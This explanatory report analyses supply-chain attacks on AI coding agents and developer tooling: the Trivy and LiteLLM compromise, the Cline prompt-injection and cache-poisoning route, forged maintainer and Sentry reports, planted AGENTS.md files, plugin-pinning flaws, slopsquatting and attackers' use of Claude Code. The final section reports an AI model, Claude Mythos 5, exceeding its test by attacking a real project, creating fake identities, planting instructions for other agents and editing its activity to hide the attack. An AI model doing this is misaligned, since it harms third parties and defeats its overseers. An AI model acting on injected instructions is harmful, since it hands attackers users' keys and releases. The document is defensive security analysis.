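More than 10,000 automated workflows refer to trivy-action, according to Proulx, but nobody has published a count of those that ran it during the 12 hours. The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud account on 19 March. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days later, after the attackers had used the key to create another one and explore the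 account. An extortion group later published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service.

CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the key came from the Trivy attack. The dates match, the malware was designed to steal this kind of key, and the Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy received through normal updates. This is strong circumstantial evidence, and CERT-EU has less reason than a security vendor to exaggerate the attack.

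The attack also reached LiteLLM, a gateway that many AI agents depend on. It lets a program use models from different companies through one interface, so it often handles access keys for several of them. On 24 March someone published two harmful versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained code that stole cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. Users could receive these versions without choosing LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks and MCP servers install it automatically.

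LiteLLM's developers believe that the attackers got in through Trivy. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), their build pipeline ran the latest available version of Trivy as a security check, and every step shared one environment, which contained the permanent keys for publishing LiteLLM. A compromised scanner could read those keys, and anyone who had them could upload a package without changing LiteLLM's source code. The explanation fits the dates, but when the developers published it, the security firm Mandiant was still helping them confirm the source of the breach.

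*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach through LiteLLM. The company said it was "one of thousands" affected, but nobody has independently confirmed that figure. An extortion group claims to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, but there is no report that anyone altered the training data.

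### Why attackers choose security tools

Scanners need broad read access, but their owners often give them more than they need. LiteLLM's scanner could read the keys used to publish packages, which it did not need. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* warns that some users had connected Trivy to the control interface of their container system, and tells them to treat the whole machine as compromised.

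Scanners also run automatically, often on every proposed change, so attackers can get harmful code to run without persuading anyone to open a file. In one project that StepSecurity monitored, an update program proposed switching to the harmful version of trivy-action, and the pipeline ran that version to test the proposal.

People also trust what a security tool reports. An attacker who deceives an AI analyst wants to change its findings, but the Trivy attackers left the scan results intact because a normal-looking scan gave users no reason to investigate. *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), an alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, lists other affected software, including tools from the security company Checkmarx and ordinary software packages. Investigators blame the attacks on a group called TeamPCP. Its name appears in the malware, although Aqua Security notes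 that this could be a false flag.

### What each fix would have stopped

Pinning means specifying exactly which version of a component to use. A version number is enough on a registry that never lets anyone replace a published version, but not on GitHub, where a tag can be moved to a different commit. Developers there have to pin a commit's hash, which changes if anyone alters the code. Users who had pinned trivy-action to a recent, genuine commit were safe. LiteLLM's official container image, whose developers had pinned the versions of its components, was also unaffected.

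Pinning has three weaknesses, all of which appeared in this attack. First, a pinned component can fetch something that isn't pinned, as versions of trivy-action from before April 2025 did when they fetched setup-trivy by its tag. Second, an update program can move the pin to a harmful commit, as one proposed doing in the project that StepSecurity monitored. Third, a pin can point to the wrong code from the start. To build the harmful Trivy release, the attackers pinned a standard step to a malicious commit, a change that looked like good practice.

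GitHub also offers immutable releases, which lock a version after publication. The maintainers credit this feature with protecting the one tag that the attackers didn't move. Aqua Security gives a second explanation, that this tag already pointed to the code the attackers were using as their base, and moving it might have drawn attention. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" label beside the altered tags too, so the label shows at most that nobody can change a version now, not that the version is genuine.

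LiteLLM's developers also plan to wait before adopting new versions. Waiting a day would have avoided every harmful new release in the table, since none lasted more than about 12 hours. It would not have helped with the moved tags, because those versions appeared old. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else installs the new version first and notices the problem.

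Short-lived credentials limit how long a theft remains useful. If LiteLLM's pipeline ran a malicious version of Trivy during one of the periods in the table, the stolen publishing key still worked at least 33 hours later. A key that expired after an hour would have prevented the upload. A short expiry would have helped the European Commission less, because the attackers used the stolen key on the day they got it and created a new one. If the maintainers' explanation is correct, cancelling every old credential before issuing new ones would probably have prevented the March attack.

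Isolating each step of the pipeline would have protected LiteLLM even with a compromised scanner and permanent keys. Its developers are now separating security scans from publishing so that the scanner cannot read the publishing keys. This would not have protected Trivy's release, because the attackers put their code inside the step that needed its publishing keys.

Restricting the addresses a pipeline can contact would have blocked the malware's main route for sending out stolen data. But if the malware found a suitable GitHub token, it could also upload the data to a new public project in the victim's own account, and most such pipelines need access to GitHub.

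None of these measures would stop the messages in macOS.Gaslight from influencing an AI analyst. SentinelLABS advises developers to be prepared to keep such text away from the model entirely. For example, ordinary software could run a suspicious program on an isolated machine and give the model only a list of what the program did. For macOS.Gaslight, that list might have been short, because the sample lacked settings that the program needs from its operator. The researchers learned much of what they know about the program from text in the file, including the names of settings for a Linux version they have not seen.

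## Incident reports: coding agents and build pipelines

In February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attacker probably obtained the publishing key by deceiving an AI agent that Cline's developers used to sort bug reports. The attackers who replaced Trivy a few weeks later did not have to deceive an AI.

### From a bug report to the release process

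On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to their GitHub project to sort the bug reports and requests that users post there, which GitHub calls issues. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and ran as an automated job that anyone with a GitHub account could start by opening an issue. The job let the agent run any shell command on the machine, change files and fetch web pages.

*Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The job copied each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. In tests on a copy of the project, Khan used a title containing a fake tool error and an instruction to install a helper package. Packages can run their own scripts during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect the code first. The agent complied every time, though the report does not give the number of attempts.

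The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write in issues, but not change the code. An attacker could get around this limit through GitHub's cache, where automated jobs keep files such as downloaded packages to avoid fetching them again. All jobs on a project's main branch have access to the same cache, even if they never use it.

A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. It did this once a day until November 2025 and has done it immediately since then. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entries, and save poisoned files under the same names, all within minutes.

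At about 2 a.m. UTC every night, another job built a test version of Cline with packages from that cache. This job held the keys for publishing on npm and on two marketplaces for code-editor extensions. Cline built its final releases in a separate job that did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly job's keys could also publish final releases. The marketplaces tie a key to the publisher and npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both nightly and final releases.

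### Seven weeks of warnings

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email, tried again three times, and published it on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers removed the job within 30 minutes and began to replace their keys.

The next day, an anonymous emailer claimed to have working keys for npm and one of the marketplaces, and Khan forwarded the information to Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced every publishing key, but someone had deleted the wrong npm key. The developers had checked npm's management page, which showed no active keys, but the exposed key did not appear there.

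On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, somebody used the key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an added script that also installed OpenClaw, the agent software mentioned in the Trivy case. Cline published a clean version almost eight hours later.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* collects the main reports. According to one, StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, so most of the eight hours passed after that alert. According to another, the package was downloaded about 90,000 times a week. At that average rate, there would be about 4,300 downloads in eight hours, though some downloads are automatic and some are of older versions.

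Cline calls the payload benign and found no sign that anyone took users' data. But users were lucky, because the attacker could have published anything with that key.

### What nobody has proved about the theft

Someone certainly had the npm key, because they used it, but how they got it is less certain. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matches a fault caused by Khan's public tool for poisoning caches. The failures are good evidence that someone tampered with the cache, but weaker evidence that they stole the key this way, because the fault appears when the tool's files are malformed or don't suit the machine.

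Khan considers the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear where the attack started. Neither Khan's report nor Cline's post-mortem includes a hostile issue from a real attacker or a log showing that the agent obeyed one. Cline explains what an attacker "could" have done, then describes the use of the key on 17 February. The anonymous emailer may have been the thief, the publisher, both or neither.

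Some later accounts omit this uncertainty. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the same flaw. The AI Incident Database uses "reportedly", which fits the evidence better. If the attacker got in through the agent, the Cline incident is a rare public case in which prompt injection led to a harmful release of widely used software.

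### Where the AI mattered

The table assumes that the attacker took the route Khan described.

| Step | Did it need an AI? | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text becomes a command | Yes, in this pipeline | An agent without a shell |
| A script poisons the cache | No | A separate cache for jobs that strangers can start |
| The nightly job runs the poisoned files | No | A release process that never uses the cache |
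| The nightly key can publish a final release | No | A separate package and key for test versions |
| The key still works after the disclosure | No | A test that the old key no longer works |

Even the first step does not always need an AI. In the February breach of Trivy, an automated job ran code from a stranger's proposed change. Cline's agent created a similar opening in a bug-sorting job that would otherwise have had no reason to run a stranger's code.

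Removing the agent's shell access would have been the best single precaution. It would have interfered little with the agent's work, since sorting issues requires only reading and labelling, but it would have helped only if the thief came through the agent. No matter how the thief obtained the key used for the release of 17 February, revoking it would have stopped that release, but by then the thief might already have had working keys for more than a week.

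In its first reply to Khan, Cline credited its rule that a maintainer must approve each production release. That rule applies only to Cline's own pipeline, so it does not stop someone who holds the key from uploading a package directly.

### A hijacked coding assistant

In September 2026, the security company Mandiant reported an intrusion at a business that provides software online (summarised in Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*). The attacker took over an active session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a poisoned Python package that stole GitHub keys and source code. The attacker then released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through roughly 100 of the victim's internal repositories and poisoned one of the victim's own packages.

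Trent's summary does not explain how the attacker took over the session, so it is hard to judge how much the AI assistant contributed. An attacker with that much control may have had other ways to get the package installed. The assistant's recommendation at least gave the developer a reason to trust the package.

### Demonstrations against repository bots

Other projects had bots with weaknesses like Cline's. A month before the Cline disclosure, Khan published *Copilot or Coconspirator*, on tricking GitHub Copilot into revealing secrets. The most serious demonstration was Worty and Madder's *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (November 2026), which showed that an attacker could use an issue-labelling bot in OpenAI's Codex project to reach the process that publishes Codex.

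Codex's bot ran in a sandbox, whereas Cline's post-mortem does not mention one for its agent. Worty and Madder, who work for Depi, a company that sells supply-chain security, used a prompt injection to run code inside Codex's sandbox. They then escaped from it, read secrets from the machine's memory and poisoned the cache. They describe a poisoned release only as something a real attacker could have produced. Their result is still a strong argument against relying on a sandbox alone when a public bot shares a cache with the release process.

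By contrast, the AI reviewer that hackerbot-claw tried to deceive had too few permissions to reach its project's code.

### Forged authors and forged results

Some agents have instructions to trust only certain people, such as a project's maintainers. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) shows how an attacker can abuse such a rule. GitHub records who wrote each comment, but the model receives the author's name as text alongside the comment. An attacker can write text that the model mistakes for a maintainer's name, making the attacker's command look like a fix from that maintainer.

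The three coding agents in this test ask the user before they run any shell command. The researchers argue that this protection fails because the agent's explanation of why the command is needed repeats the false claim that a maintainer suggested it, so a user who trusts the maintainer is likely to approve. This is plausible, but deceiving the agent doesn't show how often real users would approve.

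A related attack forges the record of a tool call. If an agent accepts such a record as its own work, an attacker could make it believe that a test had passed or a scan had found nothing when neither had run. To guard against both forgeries, the harness should keep authorship and tool results separate from text that outsiders can write, because an instruction to trust only maintainers doesn't help if the model can't tell who they are.

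A forged error report can have the same effect. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test by Tenet Security that used Sentry, a service that collects errors from running applications. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key for sending it errors, so anyone can copy the key and send a false report. The report includes the attacker's command, presented as a fix and formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent reads the report through an MCP server and runs the command with the developer's permissions.

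Tenet reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not stop the attack. It resembles an attack by Pasquini and colleagues, who planted false diagnoses in application logs.

Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use to send false errors. This figure doesn't measure how many have agents that would obey them. An organisation is at risk only if it also connects a coding agent to Sentry and lets the agent run commands. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high number of exposed organisations.

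### Hidden instructions on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents and found 43 attacks. In 44% of them, the attacker tried to steal the agent's secrets. One example was a false update to the instructions of an issue-labelling agent, the kind of agent also targeted at Cline. In another 37%, the attacker tried to make the agent do an unwanted job, such as promoting an account or adding a feature with a hidden backdoor.

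Researchers may have created at least some of the 43. Six send data to services that security testers often use to confirm that an injection worked, and several of the targets pay rewards for reported flaws. The count also includes attempts, so it does not show how many agents followed the injected instructions.

Defensive messages were eight times as common as attacks, with 345 cases. More than half told agents to leave alone the part of a form meant for humans, and about a third asked agents to identify themselves. Some set a trap, such as asking any agent to add a harmless mark to its proposal so that maintainers could recognise it.

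Hidden text addressed to agents is difficult to filter because blocking all of it would also block legitimate requests from maintainers. Some legitimate text is also risky. One research project includes instructions for any coding agent to download, install and start a full training run without asking the user for confirmation.

### The file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also load some files as instructions. Codex, Cursor and others look for AGENTS.md in the folder where they start, while Claude Code uses its own version, CLAUDE.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md since September if CLAUDE.md is missing.

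Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a hostile AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a coding agent following it tried to install a known malicious package. The company's monitoring software blocked the installation. The file's instructions were for the agent to change its own configuration, after which it could install malware or give away its login token.

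This was a real attempt, and Forever stopped it before any harmful code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can choose its name and contents. To show that this works, Forever's researchers built such a page and ran the full attack on Codex and Claude Code. But the customer could also have received the file another way, such as in a larger download. The web route is therefore a demonstration, although the article's subtitle states that attackers are using it.

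In *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, rulestack reports that in Forever's tests, Codex obeyed such files in over 90% of tries and Claude Code in about half. Forever also found that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. It sells monitoring for AI agents, so its customers may use agents more than other companies do.

OpenAI and Anthropic could limit which instruction files their agents follow, although Forever argues that they have nothing to patch because the agents are supposed to follow these files. Operating systems already ask for approval before they run a program from the internet. A harness could do the same with any instruction file that has appeared or changed since the user last approved the folder, or it could ignore such files in Downloads.

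### Settings that run commands

Some settings files are more dangerous than instruction files, because the computer runs the commands in them directly, while an instruction file works only if the model follows it. Claude Code, for example, can run a command from its settings file whenever a session starts.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that the Miasma worm, a relative of Shai-Hulud, planted the same harmful program in seven kinds of settings file, including those for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and the editor VS Code. Opening an infected project or installing its packages could start the program. Trent notes that such settings can remain after the user removes the package that planted them, because they are stored elsewhere.

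Git, which most developers use to record changes to code, has settings that can start commands. Researchers at Manifold Security found eight flaws that let attackers run commands through these settings in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Four were still open when 송 (2026) reported them on 3 September in *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행*. A model that recognised every prompt injection would not prevent these attacks, because the model does not control whether the command runs.

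Documentation can mislead an agent too. Many websites publish an llms.txt file to guide AI tools through their contents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found such files with unclaimed references on 120 domains. An attacker who claimed one of these references could supply harmful code to any agent that followed the file, without changing the file or the website.

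### A tampered extension

On 29 October 2026, an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users.

The extension tried to give the attacker permanent remote access. It failed on most computers, partly because of errors in its code and partly because it lacked administrator rights. Even so, it added the attacker's login key, installed scripts that kept trying to connect, and sent the attacker details about the computer. Cursor warns that uninstalling the extension may not remove these scripts.

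Cursor replaced its own keys and rebuilt the marketplace afterwards, which suggests that the attacker got into the marketplace itself. Cursor's notice does not explain how. The English notice lists only version 2.1.313 as harmful, but the Japanese one also lists 2.1.312, so users would be wise to check for both.

The attacker used a popular AI product's name to distribute ordinary malware, much as the Trivy attackers used a trusted scanner. This did not require deceiving a model. Coding tools are attractive for this purpose because developers' computers often hold keys to other systems.

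### Pinned plugins that were not what they seemed

To prevent such substitutions, plugin marketplaces can pin each plugin to the hash of a reviewed commit. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but never checked which code they had received.

In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) traces the problem to how Git handles branch names. Developers can name branches, which are separate lines of development that can change at any time. If a branch has the same name as a commit's hash, Git can choose the branch instead of the commit. Someone who controls a plugin's repository can therefore put harmful code in such a branch, and the agent will install it while reporting that it installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different error with the same result.

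The victim doesn't have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. But the attacker must already control the plugin's repository, as its owner or by taking it over. GitHub also rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the main version of the attack needs a plugin on another host. AIR claims the flaw affected millions of agents, but it counts everyone who used the vulnerable programs, and its report does not describe any real attack.

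The fix is a single check in which the agent compares the fetched code's hash with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI have added this check. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

Red Hat (2026) warns that if a plugin is not pinned to a specific version, users receive whatever is on the main branch when they install it. A single harmful commit then reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Red Hat adds that plugins run without a sandbox and with all of the user's permissions. One component can also start another, even though the user approved only the first installation. For example, a skill can run a script that contacts an MCP server.

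### Counting harmful skills

Skills, which may contain only prose, are even easier to publish than plugins. Estimates of how many are harmful vary widely. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which 13.4% of skills had at least one critical problem, and a later analysis that confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000, or about 0.16%.

Most of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. Snyk's critical problems include exposed passwords, which can result from carelessness, whereas the second study counted only skills it had confirmed as malicious. The lower figure is the better estimate of deliberate attacks, but it is probably still too low, because a scanner built for code can miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary prose.

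A single attacker who imitated well-known brands published more than half of the 157 malicious skills, so the total can change quickly when one person starts or stops publishing. In the ClawHavoc campaign, many skills contained instructions for agents to download a program that steals browser passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

The share of skills that are malicious is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since one popular malicious skill can do more harm than many unused ones. AIR reports that its researchers published a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. It also counts 925 existing skills, used by 134,000 agents, that attackers could take over through the repositories behind them. AIR presents both findings as demonstrations of what an attacker could do. They measure how far a skill can spread but don't include how often models refuse to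 follow one.

### Separating public text from release keys

Cline's developers concluded that giving their bot a shell was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". They removed the bot and plan to give any successor read-only access without a shell. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to tools for reading files and the few GitHub commands its job requires. A hijacked bot could still apply a wrong label or post a false comment, but these are easy to correct.

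Coding agents on developers' computers are harder to restrict in this way. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that they are productive because they can run commands without asking at each step. A better compromise here is to let the agent use a shell inside a container that holds no permanent keys. Worty and Madder's escape shows that a container can fail, so the host machine should not hold release keys either.

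Test releases need their own package name as well as their own key. If both keys can publish the same package, someone who steals the test key can still reach all users. With a separate name, someone who stole the key from Cline's nightly job could have reached only people who had chosen test versions.

### Release attestations

A release attestation is a signed statement that links a published package to its source commit and the automated job that built it. Cline now uses attestations for its npm package. When the release job runs, npm accepts GitHub's confirmation of the job's identity instead of a stored key, so an attacker has no permanent npm key to steal.

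Attestations can expose a package that someone uploaded from outside the project's build pipeline, like Cline 2.3.0, but only if the project always publishes with an attestation and somebody checks for it. Cline introduced attestations with version 2.4.0, so a missing one would not have looked unusual in February. A developer's signature could similarly expose an altered copy of an extension if the editor checks it before installation.

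An attestation shows where a package came from, but not whether it is safe. If an attacker poisons a cache that the release job uses, the job itself builds the harmful package, so the attestation is genuine. It correctly identifies the commit and the job, even though the harmful code came from the poisoned cache. Cline therefore also removed the cache from every job that handles publishing keys.

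### Reviewing instructions as code

Developers usually review changes to documentation less carefully than changes to code, which is risky when an agent follows instructions in the documentation. A project can require a maintainer's approval for any change to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, skills or settings that start commands, and can have its bots load these files only from the approved main branch. Loading them only from that branch would have blocked hackerbot-claw's attempt to replace an AI reviewer's instructions through a proposed change.

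The reviewer has to read the raw file, because GitHub's formatted view can hide comments that an agent still receives. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* includes a message that describes itself as invisible to human reviewers. Reviewing project files won't catch a file that arrives outside the project, as in the Downloads case. The simplest precaution in that case is to start the agent in a folder that contains only the project.

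## Code generators: flaws in their output and use by attackers

A coding agent can harm its users by mistakenly writing insecure code, even if nobody has hijacked it or planted a backdoor in its model. Attackers can also use coding agents to write malware or break into networks. Researchers can measure an agent's mistakes by giving it a task and attacking the code it writes. To study deliberate misuse, they depend on the cases that AI companies and investigators happen to detect.

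### How often generated code is insecure

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from 150 real security flaws and removed the code around each one. Agents had to rewrite a function, a whole file or a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. In one scenario, the code builds and runs a system command, and the agent has to realise that a user could slip a second command into the input. Hidden tests checked whether the finished code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

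The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but their code also passed the security tests for only 16.4% to 25.1% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best. For every model, about two-thirds or more of the working solutions were insecure.

These tasks are harder than ordinary programming. Each comes from a place where developers had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured flaws that were in large projects and took many lines to fix. Because the tasks were chosen this way, the original code would have failed every security test. The benchmark is good evidence that agents make the same security mistakes as people when nobody mentions security, but it does not show that three-quarters of all generated code is insecure, or that people write safer code.

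Other studies count different things. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an early test of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues, and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites results from Wessling and from Schreiber and Tippe. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SecureVibeBench, another benchmark built from past flaws. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined commits from real users of coding agents.

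| Study | Code examined | Judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot's suggestions where security mattered | Code scanner and people | About 40% vulnerable |
| Wessling | Samples from AI models | Security tests | 45% failed |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools | Code scanner | 12.1% of files had a weakness |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 tasks in C and C++ | Tests and code analysis | Best agent correct and secure on 23.8% |
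| *SWE-chat* | Real users' commits | Code scanner | Agent-written commits had 3.8 times the human rate |

The figure from GitHub is probably lower because many ordinary files have little to do with security. A scanner recognises only certain patterns, so it misses some flaws and reports some that nobody could exploit.

Only the last row compares AI with people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that benchmarks typically lack human-written code for the same tasks. *SWE-chat* includes human commits for comparison, but people choose which jobs to hand over entirely to an agent. If they delegate quick prototypes and write sensitive code themselves, some of the difference between their code and the agent's comes from the jobs. Earlier experiments with programmers who used an AI assistant led to partly conflicting conclusions.

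A coding agent's new code can be far less secure when the existing project is insecure, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). The agent reads existing code to learn the project's conventions, so it can copy an old flaw into each new feature. A team that fixes its old flaws first may therefore get safer code from the same agent.

### From flawed tasks to flawed products

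The number of flaws that reach users depends on more than the failure rate per task. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks, 100 of which involve security, and 75% of those 100 solutions have a flaw. If developers keep 60% of the flawed solutions, 45 remain. Review might catch a third of them, leaving 30, and perhaps half of those run where an attacker can reach them. Users then receive 15 exploitable flaws per 1,000 tasks.

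Only the 60% figure comes from data. *SWE-chat* found that about 60% of agents' output survives into commits. The share could be higher for flawed code, because developers mostly discard code that doesn't work, and insecure code usually works.

The amount of code matters as much as the flaw rate. If agents halve their flaw rate but write three times as much code, the number of flaws rises by half. Review may also catch fewer of them. In *SWE-chat*, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases, and Claude Code and similar agents asked the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

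### Packages that do not exist

A model sometimes recommends a software package that doesn't exist, because the name resembles names it has learned. An attacker can ask the model many programming questions, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them. A developer who later gets the same recommendation and follows it installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

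In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of how often code generators name packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist, so these models did no better than the best one of 2024. The only open model tested, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. Small open models remain much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2%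 of the packages it named.

Churilov's rates count a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it, so they leave out the most dangerous names, which attackers had already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a broader definition and found that half of the wrong names from small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, so checking that a package exists would not catch them.

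Confirmed abuse is rare so far. Within six months, packages had been registered under about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study. Churilov had accidentally published a list of such names, but attackers did not register the listed names noticeably faster than the others. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously been used for malware that the registries removed, and somebody registered another with malware after the experiment. That does not prove slopsquatting, because an attacker could have chosen the name for its resemblance to a real package.

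All five models invented 104 of the names. Where the registry permits it, one registration could catch users of several companies' models.

A developer who types an install command sees the package name and may look it up. An agent that installs packages itself can choose the name, download the package and run its installation script before anyone looks. If the agent invents a name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and the agent has to try something else. But if an attacker has registered that name, the installation succeeds, and there is no installation error to indicate the mistake.

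Bloom Security found that agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026). Bloom sells protection against the risks of such installations, and nearly all of these packages may be harmless, but anyone is unlikely to look up 350 names a month. A company could instead let agents install approved packages freely and require a person's approval for any package the company has never used.

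### What attackers have done with AI

The main evidence of deliberate misuse comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Claude looked for ways into networks, collected passwords, helped decide which files to take and wrote ransom notes. The same report described a ransomware seller who apparently could not have written the software without Claude.

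Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made four to six important decisions per campaign. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work.

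Anthropic based its estimate of the AI's share of the work on the attackers' use of its service, which is much better evidence than the style of a finished program. But it did not publish the full records, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate also doesn't measure how much of the skill came from the AI. The attack depends on choosing a target and building the system that directs the agents, even though these tasks may take little time compared with thousands of automated steps.

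OpenAI described a more modest change in October 2025. It found that attackers were mainly using AI to speed up their existing methods. Its models refused openly malicious requests, but some users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and assembled them into malware. OpenAI's cases and Anthropic's need not conflict, because an agent that runs commands can take over more of an attack than a chatbot that writes code for someone else to run.

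In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, described malware that queries a language model while it runs. The group had malware samples and records from Google's own services. One program, which it attributed to a Russian military hacking group, queried an open model for commands to collect documents from computers in Ukraine. Another, still experimental, used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Other investigators can check the evidence from malware samples, because the requests to the model are in the program.

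A more recent report by CrowdStrike, a security company that does not depend on one AI provider's records, found four previously unreported groups using Claude and DeepSeek's open models in attacks between May and August 2026, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The groups often got around the models' safeguards by claiming the work was authorised security testing. A model has trouble detecting this lie because real testers ask for many of the same things.

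### Malware that used the victim's AI tools

In August 2025, attackers published harmful versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. They had obtained the publishing key through an automated GitHub job that could run a command hidden in the title of a proposed change. Khan later described a very similar route for Cline, except that it involved deceiving an AI.

The harmful versions ran a script as soon as they were installed. It looked for AI command-line tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's computer. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and asked it to list files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a new public project in the victim's GitHub account. The harmful versions were available for about five hours.

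The attackers did not need their own AI account, and the search ran in a program that the victim had installed and trusted. But the AI was only a small part of the attack. Some of the assistants refused the request, and the script used ordinary code to take GitHub and npm keys, so a victim without any AI tools would still have lost them.

Removing the AI tools would therefore have given little protection. Keeping permanent keys off the computer would have helped against both kinds of search. Developers of AI tools could also make it harder for another program to switch off permission prompts, for example by requiring a person to confirm the change.

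### When the agent itself is the attacker

In all these cases, a person wanted the attack to happen, but in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible within the rules.

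AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 detected a machine in the test network contacting GitHub. By Anthropic's account, which Bot Mutiny summarises, the model predicted that the machine would download code from a particular project there, run by developers unconnected with the test. The model proposed a malicious change to the project, then created fake identities to vouch for the change and press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions for other AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

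The maintainer refused the change. Another person opened some of the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the project. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but noted that in several cases the attack failed because people were careful, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped it.

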